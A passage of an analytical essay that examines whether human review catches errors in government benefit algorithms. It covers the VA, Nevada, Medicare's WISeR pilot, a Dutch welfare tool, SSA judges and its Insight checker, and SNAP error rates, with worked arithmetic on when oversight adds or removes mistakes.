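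Aged care offers the best chance of a proper test, since the system is still running and the Ombudsman didn't measure its clinical accuracy. Before seeing the algorithm's result, assessors could record the level they think is right. Independent clinicians could then visit a sample of the people for whom the two levels differ, without knowing which level came from the assessor. If the clinicians mostly agreed with the algorithm, the government would have some justification for restricting overrides. If they mostly agreed with the assessors, the assessors' reasons would show which facts the rules had left out.

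## Does human review catch a machine's mistakes?

Letting Australian aged-care assessors override the algorithm again will help older people only if the assessors notice its wrong results and leave most of its right ones alone. Policymakers who require human review usually treat an official's approval as a safeguard without checking how many mistakes officials catch or how many they add.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

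Green (2022) examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, counts 41 of them. Green argues that people often can't do the checking these policies require, and that their approval lends legitimacy to systems nobody has shown to be safe. This creates "a false sense of security", and both the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility.

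An oversight rule could therefore leave claimants worse off than no rule at all. Suppose a tool wrongly refuses 5% of applicants. An agency would never let it act alone, but buys it because an official will check every refusal. If officials uphold nearly all the refusals, applicants will suffer mistakes they would have avoided had the agency not trusted the check.

Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. The agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) quotes an op-ed in which Green extends the warning about human oversight even to "meaningful" human involvement, which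 usually means more than a signature.

Agencies can't collect evidence about review before anyone has used the tool, but a trial would largely solve this problem. Officials could review the tool's recommendations on real files for a few months while the agency continued to decide those cases the old way.

### When review adds more errors than it removes

The trial would need to measure both the errors that reviewers correct and the errors they introduce, as an invented example shows. A program recommends an outcome in 1,000 cases and gets 50 of them wrong. Officials review every case and catch 40% of the wrong recommendations, which corrects 20 cases and leaves 30 errors. They also overturn 3% of the 950 right recommendations, which adds 28.5 errors on average. The average total after review is 58.5 errors, compared with 50 if the agency had accepted every recommendation unread.

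These officials aren't especially careless, since they leave 97% of the right recommendations alone. But there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one, so even a low rate of mistaken overturning does a lot of damage. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

(share of wrong recommendations caught) × *e* > (share of right recommendations overturned) × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the program's error rate. Here the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.0285.

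| What changes | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Officials catch 60% of wrong recommendations | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Officials overturn only 2% of right ones | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| The program makes 100 errors | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| The program makes 20 errors | 20 | 8 | 29.4 | 41.4 |
| Officials review only the 200 most doubtful cases, which contain 40 of the errors | 50 | 16 | 4.8 | 38.8 |

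With the other figures unchanged, the officials would correct as many errors as they introduce if they caught 57% of the wrong recommendations, if they overturned 2.1% of the right ones, or if the program's error rate were 7%. The same officials do more harm as the program improves. If it makes only 20 errors, they roughly double the total. An agency that showed that review was worthwhile with an early version of its software would have to check again after each big improvement.

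Reviewing only the doubtful cases gives the best result in the table and takes a fifth of the work. But it depends on the program's ability to identify doubtful cases, and no official sees the ten errors it makes with confidence.

Counting how often officials overrule the machine can badly mislead a manager about how many of its mistakes they catch. In the first row, officials overturn 48.5 of the 1,000 recommendations, almost exactly the number the program got wrong, but only 41% of those overrides are correct.

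The total number of errors also doesn't show who bears them. Suppose the program refuses 400 claims, 30 of them wrongly, and wrongly approves another 20. If officials review only the refusals, with the same skill as before, they approve 12 people who were wrongly refused and about 11 who aren't entitled to the benefit. Total errors fall only from 50 to 49, but wrongful denials fall from 30 to 18. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful grant, as in the earlier examples, the review is well worth doing.

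### Measuring automation bias

Automation bias lowers the share of wrong recommendations that officials catch. An official affected by it makes a mistake she would not have made without seeing the recommendation. Researchers can distinguish such mistakes from ordinary errors by giving the same files to two randomly chosen groups of officials and showing a deliberately wrong recommendation to only one group.

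If 80% of the officials who see no recommendation decide the files correctly, but only 40% of those who see a wrong one do, the bad advice has lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. If both groups score 40%, the files are hard, and hiding the recommendation wouldn't help.

Planting errors also reduces the checking an agency has to do. To measure a catch rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, an agency needs to see how officials respond to about 92 wrong recommendations, and more if a few officials handle most of them. If the program errs in 5% of cases, the agency would have to re-examine about 1,850 live cases to find that many. It could instead add false recommendations to the normal workload and correct them before any decision went out. But officials may read more carefully when they know they are being tested, and planted mistakes may be easier to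 spot than real ones, so a high catch rate in the test wouldn't prove that officials catch real mistakes as often.

Officials can also trust a machine too little. In 2021, Connecticut worked with the consulting firm Deloitte on a bot that sorted food-benefit renewals by whether the household's circumstances had changed. Workers didn't need to verify renewals that the bot had cleared. Yet Ho and colleagues report that the average time to a decision rose, apparently in part because workers had too little training, mistrusted the bot and redid its work. In one state with this kind of software, some workers thought the bot's comments came from a colleague who was shirking.

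The time to a decision is a rough measure, since it includes days spent waiting for claimants to reply. We also can't tell from it whether the workers who repeated the bot's checks found any mistakes. If they did, the delay had a benefit, and training that only taught staff to trust the bot would have removed that benefit along with the delay.

### Veterans' claims with and without an employee

In July 2026, the acting deputy chief information officer of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told a House hearing that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports the decision, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. The department had 600,000 claims pending, 80% of them in the evidence-gathering stage, and hoped that AI would speed them up.

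Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that staff cuts since January 2025 had affected 2,700 claims examiners and made it harder to keep a person involved. She said that the new tools often produced incorrect information and that VA punished employees who missed their production targets. If so, examiners risk a penalty when they investigate a doubtful summary instead of accepting it.

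The department's own figures are more encouraging. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that the backlog had fallen by 66% in 14 months, to below 90,000 in March 2026. According to Legis1, VA said it had processed more than 2 million disability claims in fiscal 2026 with accuracy above 94%. That accuracy figure covers employees and software together, so it would be the same whether the software made few mistakes and employees caught none, or the software made many and employees caught most.

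In an older review, VA's inspector general examined 60 high blood pressure claims that had gone through an automated system introduced in December 2021. Fox News reports that 27% of them ended in wrong decisions. That rate alone also doesn't show how many of the mistakes came from the software and how many from staff.

The assurance about disability claims also leaves out a related program, the monthly payments to survivors of veterans who died because of their service. Since May 2020, VA has used software that can process these claims without an employee. It reads scanned death certificates and application forms, applies fixed rules, grants the claim, authorises payment and writes to the survivor. The software sends any claim it can't grant to staff, so only people may refuse one.

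VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 of these automatic grants from the year to August 2024. The inspectors reviewed two samples of 80 and found that the evidence supported most of the grants, but they estimated that at least 8,000 had a legal or procedural fault in the decision or the letter. Some faults were trivial, such as listing items in the wrong order on an internal sheet, but others could matter later. For example, at least 7,000 notices left out the findings in the survivor's favour, which bind VA if it looks at the claim again.

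At least 190 grants, or about 2%, led to improper payments, totalling about $2.7 million. The radio station WFDD (2026) described one case that the inspectors highlighted. The veteran had service-related hypertension, and the death certificate gave pulmonary hypertension, a different condition, as the cause of death, but the system treated the death as service-related.

These decisions show how little a later quality check may find. VA's checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had read the data properly, followed its rules and granted the right claims. Unlike the checklist for claims that staff decided, it didn't cover whether the letter contained what the law requires. No employee reviewed these decisions before they went out, so they can't show that employees fail to catch a machine's mistakes.

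In April 2020, just before the rollout, a VA analyst reported that the automated decisions listed no evidence except the death certificate. The office in charge decided that this was good enough and closed the report the same month. The inspectors looked at 20 more decisions from the autumn of 2025 and found similar faults.

A human reviewer might not have caught everything either. VA's manual required a long explanation of each decision, but staff who decided claims by hand often wrote a short one. After the inspectors raised this, VA dropped the requirement. The inspectors accepted that a short explanation is often enough, but pointed out that the software can't identify claims that need a longer one. VA has since revised its checklist, and the VA OIG closed the recommendation about it in July 2026. The recommendation to make the decisions and letters comply with the law was still open.

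### Five minutes for an appeal

Nevada's unemployment referees would at least see each recommendation before it took effect, but the difficulty is how much time they would spend on each one. A referee can finish fewer than three rulings in an eight-hour day if each takes three hours, but could sign 96 if each takes five minutes.

A half-hour hearing at 150 words a minute produces a transcript of 4,500 words, which takes about 18 minutes to read. A referee with five minutes can't read it all, let alone the documents. She could still do a useful check if she had conducted the hearing herself and remembered it well. Otherwise she would mostly be checking whether the program's account sounded plausible, and a language model's mistakes usually sound plausible. Green similarly told the Financial Times that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

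Nevada planned some safeguards. Officials said they had run dozens of tests on hearing transcripts before agreeing to the $1 million contract with Google, and a committee was to monitor the tool weekly while engineers adjusted it and quarterly after launch. Dozens of tests are too few to show that a tool is safe. Even if 36 tests had produced no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 8%. The tests also didn't measure how often a referee with five minutes notices a bad recommendation, because they tested only the program.

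Ho and colleagues quote a former deputy director at the US Labor Department who said it would be "a little bit concerning" if an official under pressure to clear a backlog only had to tick a box. These plans date from 2024, when the state was already using generative AI to gather information on new claims and recommend an outcome to staff.

Wisconsin avoided rushed approvals by having staff review only the claims its model hadn't cleared. This protected claimants from automatic refusals, but gave staff no routine chance to notice a wrongful grant. The model removed 169,257 holds on claims between December 2020 and June 2021. To find wrongful grants, the state would have had to re-examine a sample of the cleared claims.

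### Medicare vendors that profit from refusals

Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65, began a six-year experiment with AI-assisted review in January 2026. The experiment, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), runs in six states. Doctors who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments, such as steroid injections in the spine, must ask for approval first. Six private companies use AI to assess the requests. Medicare says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay, according to Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*.

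The treatments covered by the experiment cost $12.3 billion in 2024, mostly for skin substitutes, whose average price per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Abe Sutton, who heads the office in charge, told KFF Health News that the experiment aims to reduce inappropriate care "without delaying appropriate care" (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*).

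But the companies earn part of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* puts the share at up to 20%, while *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, puts it at up to 25%. The newsletter also says Medicare's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

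Medicare withholds payment for refusals that patients get reversed on appeal, and it pays less to companies with low scores for speed and accuracy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, found that low scores cut payments by only 5–10%. At a 20% share, a company could earn $4,240 for refusing an average skin substitute, or $3,816 after a 10% penalty. It would earn no share for approving the request. The clinician therefore works for a company whose income depends on refusals, even though her own pay may not.

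Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. In Washington State, one contractor approved 47% of the requests it decided, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*. In *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*, Fu reports that doctors complained of "blanket denials" and of patients waiting in pain.

None of this proves that clinicians are approving the software's mistakes. Medicare chose these treatments because it suspected waste, so a careful reviewer might refuse many of them. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes a research letter in the medical journal JAMA, which found that use of the treatments fell by about 20% in the six states compared with other states. The researchers couldn't say whether the treatments patients didn't receive would have been wasteful. Early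 approval rates may also reflect the state of the software. Ohio's contractor warned Medicare that it would approve every request until its system was ready.

Medicare could get much better evidence by having independent doctors review a random sample of refusals without knowing what the software or the clinician had concluded. If these doctors would have approved many of the requests, the clinicians aren't providing much protection against the software's mistakes.

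HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* quotes the company in Texas as saying that it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to refuse care. Its clinicians may therefore never see a recommendation to refuse. They would still know that the software had not approved the request, which could influence them in much the same way. Officials in Texas estimated that 62% of requests succeeded at the first attempt.

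Medicare has been watching some parts of the program closely. Within three months, it had asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, mainly because of delays, technical failures and poor communication. These problems are much easier to monitor than whether a clinician seriously reconsidered a refusal. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces about 800 more pages that EFF published in late October, which may provide more evidence.

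### Disagreeing with Avola

Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide whether people qualify for welfare. It applies written legal rules to a person's details and recommends a result. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola decides nothing by itself and the caseworker has the final say.

de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied the tool with eight people from the city government, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. One participant pointed out that the register says nothing about the conditions in which caseworkers use their final say. They may be short of time. A caseworker who rejects Avola's recommendation may also have to write a justification, which quality staff then check, while one who accepts it avoids that work.

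Quality checks of this kind can reduce errors. In the worked example, suppose a second, equally skilled official examines only the 48.5 cases that the first wants to overturn. If the two judge independently, they correct eight of the program's errors and add about one, which leaves 43 errors, compared with 50 for the program alone and 58 with one reviewer. But if the prospect of the check makes the first official so reluctant to object that she catches only 10% of the wrong recommendations, the total rises to about 48. The city could reduce that risk by also checking a sample of cases in which caseworkers agreed with Avola, and asking them to justify those decisions too.

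de Troya and colleagues describe how a wrong refusal could get through. A government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant, so Avola recommends refusing her. The caseworker thinks of the program as simply applying the law and doesn't look for a fault in the data. She approves the refusal. If the claimant complains, the complaint goes back to the caseworker responsible for her case, and nobody may ever combine it with similar complaints.

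This case is hypothetical, and the study didn't measure any actual errors. The city couldn't have supplied the figures either. Its official assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights doesn't track error rates, and describes mistakes as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. That may be true, but the city can't know without counting mistakes, and it can't tell whether its caseworkers catch them.

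### What reviewers would need

Defenders of human review can accept most of these criticisms and reply that agencies have carried out the reviews badly. A commentary in FedScoop argues that a reviewer who lacks the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge a system satisfies the rule only formally. In *PACT Act Implementation*, Orto argues on behalf of the Veterans of Foreign Wars, an American veterans' organisation, that a qualified VA employee should review everything AI produces before it takes effect. He also wants routine tests, independent validation and continuing audits, so that the employee is not the only safeguard.

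Longer reviews may reduce the time saved by less than agencies fear. If Nevada's referees spent 30 minutes on each ruling, they could read the transcript of a short hearing and still have some time to think. The state would save two and a half hours per case compared with the old method, which is 86% of what it would save with a five-minute review.

Officials need more than an override button to have real authority over a decision. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who disagrees with the program has to investigate the discrepancy, so a referee who is short of time has a reason to agree. Training should show officials real examples of the program's mistakes as well as its successes, because Connecticut's workers needed to learn when to trust the bot. An agency that records overrides should have someone re-examine a sample of them, along with a sample of the recommendations officials accepted.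 It needs both samples to calculate either of the rates that the value of review depends on.

Review can also reveal faults in a program's rules, a benefit the worked example leaves out because it treats each mistake as separate. Such a fault repeats in every similar case. If it affects 1,000 claims and officials have only a 1% chance of noticing it each time, they will notice it about ten times. That is enough if they can report the fault to someone with the power to stop the program. In 2020, one VA analyst did give a warning, but VA ignored it. Even poor reviewers can therefore help an agency discover faulty rules, though it could get much of the same benefit by having officials study a random sample of cases thoroughly instead of glancing at all of them.

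Even a well-trained official with plenty of time will miss some mistakes. If the software never collected a doctor's letter, for example, she would have to speak to the claimant or search the original records to discover the omission, which is much of the work the agency had hoped to automate.

Green's demand for public approval works only if agencies disclose what their systems do. In the PACT Act of 2022, Congress told VA to plan for automation that would not be "end-to-end" and would leave employees to approve claims. Neither VA's plan nor its 2024 supplement disclosed that software was already granting some survivors' claims with nobody involved. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office determined that Medicare should have submitted WISeR to Congress before starting it, which would have given lawmakers a chance to block the program.

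## How accurate and consistent are people and machines?

An agency that wants officials to check a machine, or a machine to check officials, needs to know how often each gets a case wrong. Agencies publish figures about their staff, but the best-known ones don't measure mistakes.

### Disability judges

In 2012, SSA's inspector general reported that the share of decisions in which judges awarded benefits ranged from 8.6% to 99.7%, according to FEDweek's *Audit Finds Wide Range of Performance by ALJs* (2017). The range was almost as wide in the year to July 2026, according to Chronicle Legal's *ALJ Approval Rates & Judge Statistics*, a private compilation of SSA's data. It covers 1,000 judges who each decided at least 50 cases that year, with rates from 8.6% to 98.2% and an average of 57.6%.

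The range of award rates depends only on the two most extreme judges, so the middle of the distribution is more informative. About half of the judges (511) awarded benefits in 50–70% of their cases, while 281 did so less often and 208 more often. Luck explains some of this spread. A judge who decides only 50 cases, each with a 57.6% chance of success, would usually award benefits in 44–71% of them. Luck can't explain the highest award rate, which came from a judge who decided 273 cases.

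Judges also hear different cases, so GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) held constant the characteristics of claimants, judges and hearing offices that it could measure. It estimated that the chance of an award on a typical claim could still vary by as much as 46 percentage points, depending on which judge heard it. SSA officials said they weren't surprised, given how complex the appeals are.

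A difference of that size implies a minimum number of errors, but it isn't an error rate. Suppose two judges hear the same 100 claims, and one grants 80 while the other grants 34. They must disagree on at least 46 claims. If each claim has only one right answer, one of them is wrong every time they disagree, so together they make at least 46 mistakes, or 23 each on average. The grant rates don't show whether the strict judge, the generous judge or both made those mistakes.

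Similar grant rates can also hide mistakes. If two judges each grant 55 of the same 100 claims, they may have as few as ten grants in common and disagree about the other 90 claims.

The calculation assumes that both judges have the same evidence. But a disability judge has to develop the record, so two judges who start with the same file may finish with different ones. Carmen Campbell's judge didn't ask what she could lift, and a judge who had asked might have reached a different result. Part of the variation that GAO found may come from how much judges ask. GAO also found, according to FEDweek, that claimants with a representative won at nearly three times the rate of those without. Representatives may find evidence that a judge would have missed, or they may mostly take clients who are likely to win.

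The variation among judges narrowed from 2007 to 2015, which GAO attributed to more quality assurance and training. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how SSA's Appeals Council carried out quality assurance. The Council's staff had been writing up reviews of judges' decisions in free text, on many different forms. The Council replaced these with a structured questionnaire based on a map of about 2,000 types of decision that the rules allow. It could then count each kind of mistake and show on colour-coded charts which hearing offices made it most often.

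The Council concluded that nearly all the mistakes were inadvertent. Adjudicators had developed shortcuts that skipped part of the required reasoning but usually led to an acceptable result. The Council wrote training materials about the most common mistakes and rewrote guidance that people kept misreading. So SSA seems to have made its judges more consistent without having machines decide anything, although nobody can say which measure helped most. GAO found that SSA ran five kinds of quality review and had not systematically evaluated them.

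A program could remove the remaining variation, but that wouldn't make its decisions right. Suppose half the judges grant a certain kind of back claim 80% of the time and the other half grant it 34% of the time, so that 57% of these claims succeed overall. A model that learns from past decisions and predicts the more common result would grant all of them. It would treat every claimant alike, even though nobody had established that the generous judges were right. If the strict half had been strict enough to bring the overall rate below 50%, the same model would have refused every claim.

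### Food-benefit denials

The claim that nearly half of food-benefit denials in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice rests on a federal measure, the case and procedural error rate. Reviewers examine a sample of cases in which a state refused, ended or suspended a household's benefits, and they count a case as an error if they find any fault in the decision, the notice, the procedure or the timing. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* puts the national rate for fiscal 2023 at 44.5% and lists the faults separately. The main ones were:

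| Fault | Share of cases reviewed |
|---|---|
| The decision was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was unclear or not specific | 15% |
| The state acted late | 13% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |

The rows overlap because one case can have several faults. The decision itself was wrong in about one case in six.

Under the federal rules in the eCFR, reviewers report procedural problems "regardless of the validity of the decision". If a household earns far too much to qualify and its refusal letter is unclear, the case counts as an error even though the household was due nothing. People often miss this distinction between procedural errors and wrong decisions. FRAC (2026), an American anti-hunger group, reads an error rate above 50% as meaning that a state wrongly refused or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants.

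The true rate of wrongful denials could be lower or higher than 17%. It could be lower because reviewers check whether the reason the state gave was correct, so they may mark a decision wrong when the household was ineligible for some other reason. It could be higher because reviewers work mainly from the case file, and FRAC points out that when an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial for failing to complete it.

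Faulty notices also do harm, because they make it harder for households to find out why they should appeal a wrong decision. In 2023, 22% of notices failed the reviewers' accuracy check. If those faults were unrelated to mistakes in the decisions, nearly 4% of the households had both a wrong decision and a faulty notice.

The rate has since fallen. It was 43.81% in fiscal 2024, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), and 38.34% in fiscal 2025, according to the *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026) from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS). States' own figures average 36.38% for October 2025 to March 2026, down from 40.22% for the same months a year earlier. South Dakota reported 6.49% and Georgia 82.81%.

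Some states' rates have changed too quickly for caseworkers' judgement to be a likely cause. New Mexico's rate fell from 53.56% in fiscal 2024 to 17.04% in fiscal 2025, while Ohio's half-year rate rose from 34% to 69%. A new form letter or a change in how the office tracks deadlines seems more plausible, because either would affect many cases at once.

The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) breaks down the mistakes that remained. Reviewers found fault with 139 of 811 denials and closures. Of these, 31 involved faulty notices, including 15 in which the state had used the wrong address. Another 18 involved late processing. Only seven involved arithmetic or miscalculated income. At least 16 arose because staff hadn't followed up on incomplete or inconsistent information.

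Using software to improve the arithmetic would have prevented very few of these errors. Software that checked addresses and warned staff about deadlines would have helped more, without deciding any claims. It would still need testing, given that the veterans' software sent faulty letters to survivors.

The better-known payment error rate, which excludes households that were refused benefits, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to USDA (2026). New Mexico attributes 72% of its payment errors to recipients who didn't give accurate information in time. A more accurate decision-maker, human or machine, would still make most of those errors if it had only the information recipients reported.

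### Insight

In most of the systems described so far, the machine produces a result and a person checks it. But with SSA's Insight, a judge decides the claim, a staff member drafts the decision, and the program checks the draft for faults.

Glaze and colleagues explain how it works. When a user runs the program, it:

1. extracts the findings and reasons from the text of the decision;
2. retrieves facts about the claimant, such as his date of birth, from SSA's case system;
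3. compares the two and looks for roughly 30 kinds of quality problem;
4. shows an alert for each possible problem, without recommending how to fix it.

Some checks apply written rules, such as comparing the claimant's age with the regulation the draft cites. Others need a classifier, a small model trained on labelled examples to recognise a certain kind of passage. Both are easier to build for disability decisions than for most legal writing because the five-step test determines which findings must appear and in what order, and staff write those findings into a standard template.

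SSA set an accuracy threshold of 80% for the flags. Whether that is good enough depends on what "accuracy" means. If it means that 80% of flags point to a real problem, one flag in five is false, which is probably tolerable for staff. If it means that the program classifies 80% of drafts correctly, a much larger share of flags could be false. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a certain fault. A program that correctly classifies 80% of the faulty drafts and 80% of the sound ones would flag 40 faulty drafts and 190 sound ones, so only 17% of its flags would be right. Neither definition measures how many kinds of fault the program never looks for.

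When SSA's inspector general surveyed staff, 80% said Insight's flags were accurate and 30% said it made their work faster. The 80% is the share of staff who considered the flags accurate, not the share of flags that were accurate, and staff who accepted a false flag wouldn't know to report it. The 30% suggests that SSA should justify Insight by its effect on quality rather than speed.

SSA's internal studies linked Insight to better drafts and to reviewers noticing more problems on appeal, but formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. In the first trial, in early 2017, appeals staff chose whether to use the checking program. If more careful staff were more likely to use it, their work would have looked better even if the program had no effect.

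Judging decisions by the number of problems found on appeal also carries some risk of circularity. Appeals staff have used Insight since late 2017 and hearing staff since late 2018. If appeals staff use it to find faults and hearing staff use it to remove the same faults before a decision goes out, that number will fall whether or not the decisions have improved in any other way. To avoid this, SSA could randomly choose some drafts to go out without an Insight check and have experienced reviewers examine both the checked and unchecked decisions without using the program.

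Such a test should count wrong outcomes separately from faulty drafting, because Insight mainly detects faulty drafting. It reads the written decision, not the medical records behind it. In Campbell's case, the judge applied the grid row that matched his findings, so Insight might well have flagged nothing, even if the finding about light work was mistaken. Glaze and colleagues accept that tools like this can't match people's accuracy until they have the same information.

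Even so, having the machine check the person has an advantage over having the person check the machine. An official who wrongly overrules a correct recommendation creates an error, whereas a false alert from Insight normally wastes only the time it takes to dismiss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts have faults, and the program produces 75 alerts, of which 60 are right. If each alert takes ten minutes to examine, staff spend 12.5 hours, including 2.5 on false alerts, and can repair 60 drafts. That time would be poorly spent if staff began to rely on the program and stopped looking for the other 40 faulty drafts.

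### Grouping similar cases

Another SSA tool changed the order in which adjudicators saw their cases and left the decisions to them. The Appeals Council and its data scientists used a clustering algorithm to divide the waiting appeals into small batches of similar cases. An adjudicator who had just looked up the rules on one problem could then apply them to several cases in a row. SSA believed that the Administrative Procedure Act prevented it from creating specialist units for different kinds of case, so the same people handled the cases as before.

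The claimed saving was 12% of the time spent on each case, but the evidence for that figure is weak. The project ran only for a limited period, and Glaze and colleagues say that it "appeared" to reduce processing time and the need to rework cases. The office was also becoming more productive for other reasons. After it set performance targets and reorganised its work, cases completed per member of staff rose from 94 in fiscal 2009 to 146 in fiscal 2013, or about 12% a year, and reached 161 by fiscal 2017. If SSA had introduced clustering between fiscal 2009 and 2013 and compared the time per case before and after, it could have found a similar saving even if clustering had no effect.

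A fair test would give some adjudicators grouped cases and others the same mix in random order. It should measure accuracy as well as time, because grouping could make mistakes more consistent. An adjudicator who misunderstands a rule may misapply it to the whole batch, whereas in a mixed queue someone might correct her before the next such case.

### Veterans' disability ratings

The US Department of Veterans Affairs rates a veteran's disability as a percentage, and a higher rating usually brings a larger monthly payment. Some of its earlier rating software gave higher awards than human raters did. That could mean the software's awards were too high, or that raters had been giving veterans less than the law allowed.

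The department would reach different conclusions about the software depending on whether it relied on appeals or on the judgment of experienced raters. Veterans appeal against ratings that seem too low, but hardly anyone appeals because a rating is too high, so the rate of successful appeals would miss almost all generous mistakes and make the software look good. If the department instead measured how often experienced raters agreed with the software, it would count every higher award as a mistake, including those that corrected the raters' own habits.

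The difference in awards alone doesn't show whether the software or the raters are more accurate. A program may add up the symptoms on a form exactly as the rating rules require, while a rater who has read the whole file discounts a symptom she doubts. She might have good grounds for doubting it, or she might have got used to disbelieving a certain kind of claim. To find out, the department would need people to re-examine cases in which the two ratings differed and identify the rule or evidence that explains each difference. Without that review, neither the software nor the raters could serve as the standard for judging the other.

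### Language models

Tests of language models, such as the audit of state chatbots and the test based on Colorado's unemployment rules, have mostly avoided this difficulty by using questions with known answers.

New York City's chatbot made errors about housing law as well as workers' tips. Ho and colleagues note that it told landlords they could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers, which would hurt tenants, and that they couldn't evict tenants for refusing to pay rent, which would hurt landlords. An agency can adjust a tool that is consistently too strict, but no simple adjustment will correct errors that run in both directions.

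Scores on tests with known answers probably overstate how well a model would do on real claims. The writer of a test case has already chosen the relevant facts and stated them clearly. A real disability file may contain duplicate records, doctors' reports that contradict each other and a claimant's account that changes over time, so the model has to find the important facts as well as apply the rules to them. Real files could be easier in one respect, since a fact missing from the main form may turn up in an attached letter.

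A low score also means little without a human score to compare it with. The platforms in the Colorado test asked for the missing fact only 15% of the time, but New Mexico's caseworkers also failed to follow up incomplete information in at least 16 of the denials and closures reviewed. Those 16 are 2% of the 811 cases reviewed, but the caseworkers' follow-up rate depends on how many files were incomplete, and most may have been complete. If 40 had gaps, caseworkers followed up 60% of them, and if 200 had gaps, 92%. The state would have to count the incomplete files before it could compare its staff with the platforms.

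States could make a much better comparison with samples they already have. In fiscal 2025, New Mexico reviewed 811 denials and closures and 1,016 cases in which households were receiving benefits. It could remove the caseworkers' conclusions from these files, have a language model decide the cases, and compare the caseworkers' and the model's decisions with the reviewers' findings. It would need both samples, because a model that approved everyone would make no wrongful denials in the first.

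The samples are roughly large enough for this test. If caseworkers get 17% of refusals wrong, as they did nationally in 2023, and a model gets only 12% wrong, a state would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 775 cases decided by each. But since reviewers usually judge a refusal from the file, the test wouldn't show how often a phone call to the household would have changed the answer.

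## What hearings, reasons and speed are worth to applicants

A phone call from a caseworker may be worth something to a family even if it doesn't change the decision, because the family can explain its situation and may learn why the state denied its claim. Tests of accuracy don't measure this, and they usually don't measure delay either, although a correct decision loses much of its value if it arrives after an eviction.

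### What a hearing can give an applicant

At a better hearing, Carmen Campbell's judge would have explained what "light work" meant, so she knew which facts mattered. She could then have described what happened when she tried to lift things. Even if she had lost, she would have known that the judge had listened to her and taken her seriously.

Explaining the law and hearing her account would also have made the decision more accurate, so supporters of automation have reason to want both. The dispute is mainly about respect, which may have value even when it does not change the decision.

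People who never reach a hearing also need to learn the law. In 2022 only a quarter of unemployed people applied for unemployment insurance, and Ho and colleagues report that most of those who didn't apply thought they weren't eligible. Many were probably right, but a short talk with someone who knew the rules might have corrected the others. Tests of accuracy on past claims leave these people out because they never filed a claim.

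Coglianese supports automation but worries that an automated government could be smarter and fairer than today's and still lack empathy. The *Mathews* test gives almost no weight to listening, so a program could pass it without anyone speaking to the claimant. He rejects a right to a human decision because officials can be cold and such a right would preserve their mistakes. He suggests that courts instead consider a right to human empathy, which would require an agency that automated its decisions to offer people someone to talk to when the stakes are high enough.

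Automation could give staff more time to talk with applicants. Coglianese cites an estimate that federal employees spend only 2% of their working time, less than an hour a week, communicating with the public and others outside their agencies. If software saved each employee two hours of paperwork a week and they spent those hours with applicants, their time on outside communication would more than triple. However, an agency with a shrinking budget might cut jobs instead.

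Under his proposal, a person listens to the applicant and a program decides the claim. Suppose the warehouse worker tells a sympathetic employee that he can't sit for more than ten minutes. If she can't add this to his file or have the claim decided again, her sympathy may only make the refusal more frustrating. She needs at least the power to reopen the case.

### Most claims never reach a judge

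Supporters of automation reply that few applicants get an attentive hearing now. The Social Security Administration received 2.1 million new disability claims in fiscal 2025 but only 414,000 hearing requests, about one for every five claims, according to its *Workload and Outcome Measures FY 2025 Actuals*. A claimant who spent the average time at each stage would have waited 226 days for a first decision, 241 for reconsideration and 284 for a hearing decision, a total of more than two years, not counting the time taken to file the appeals.

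The hearing may also be hurried. Chronicle Legal's *Social Security Hearing System Dashboard* lists 1,194 judges and 426,563 finished cases for the year to July 2026, or about 357 cases per judge. A judge who worked 40 hours every week of the year would have less than six hours per case, including time to read the medical file.

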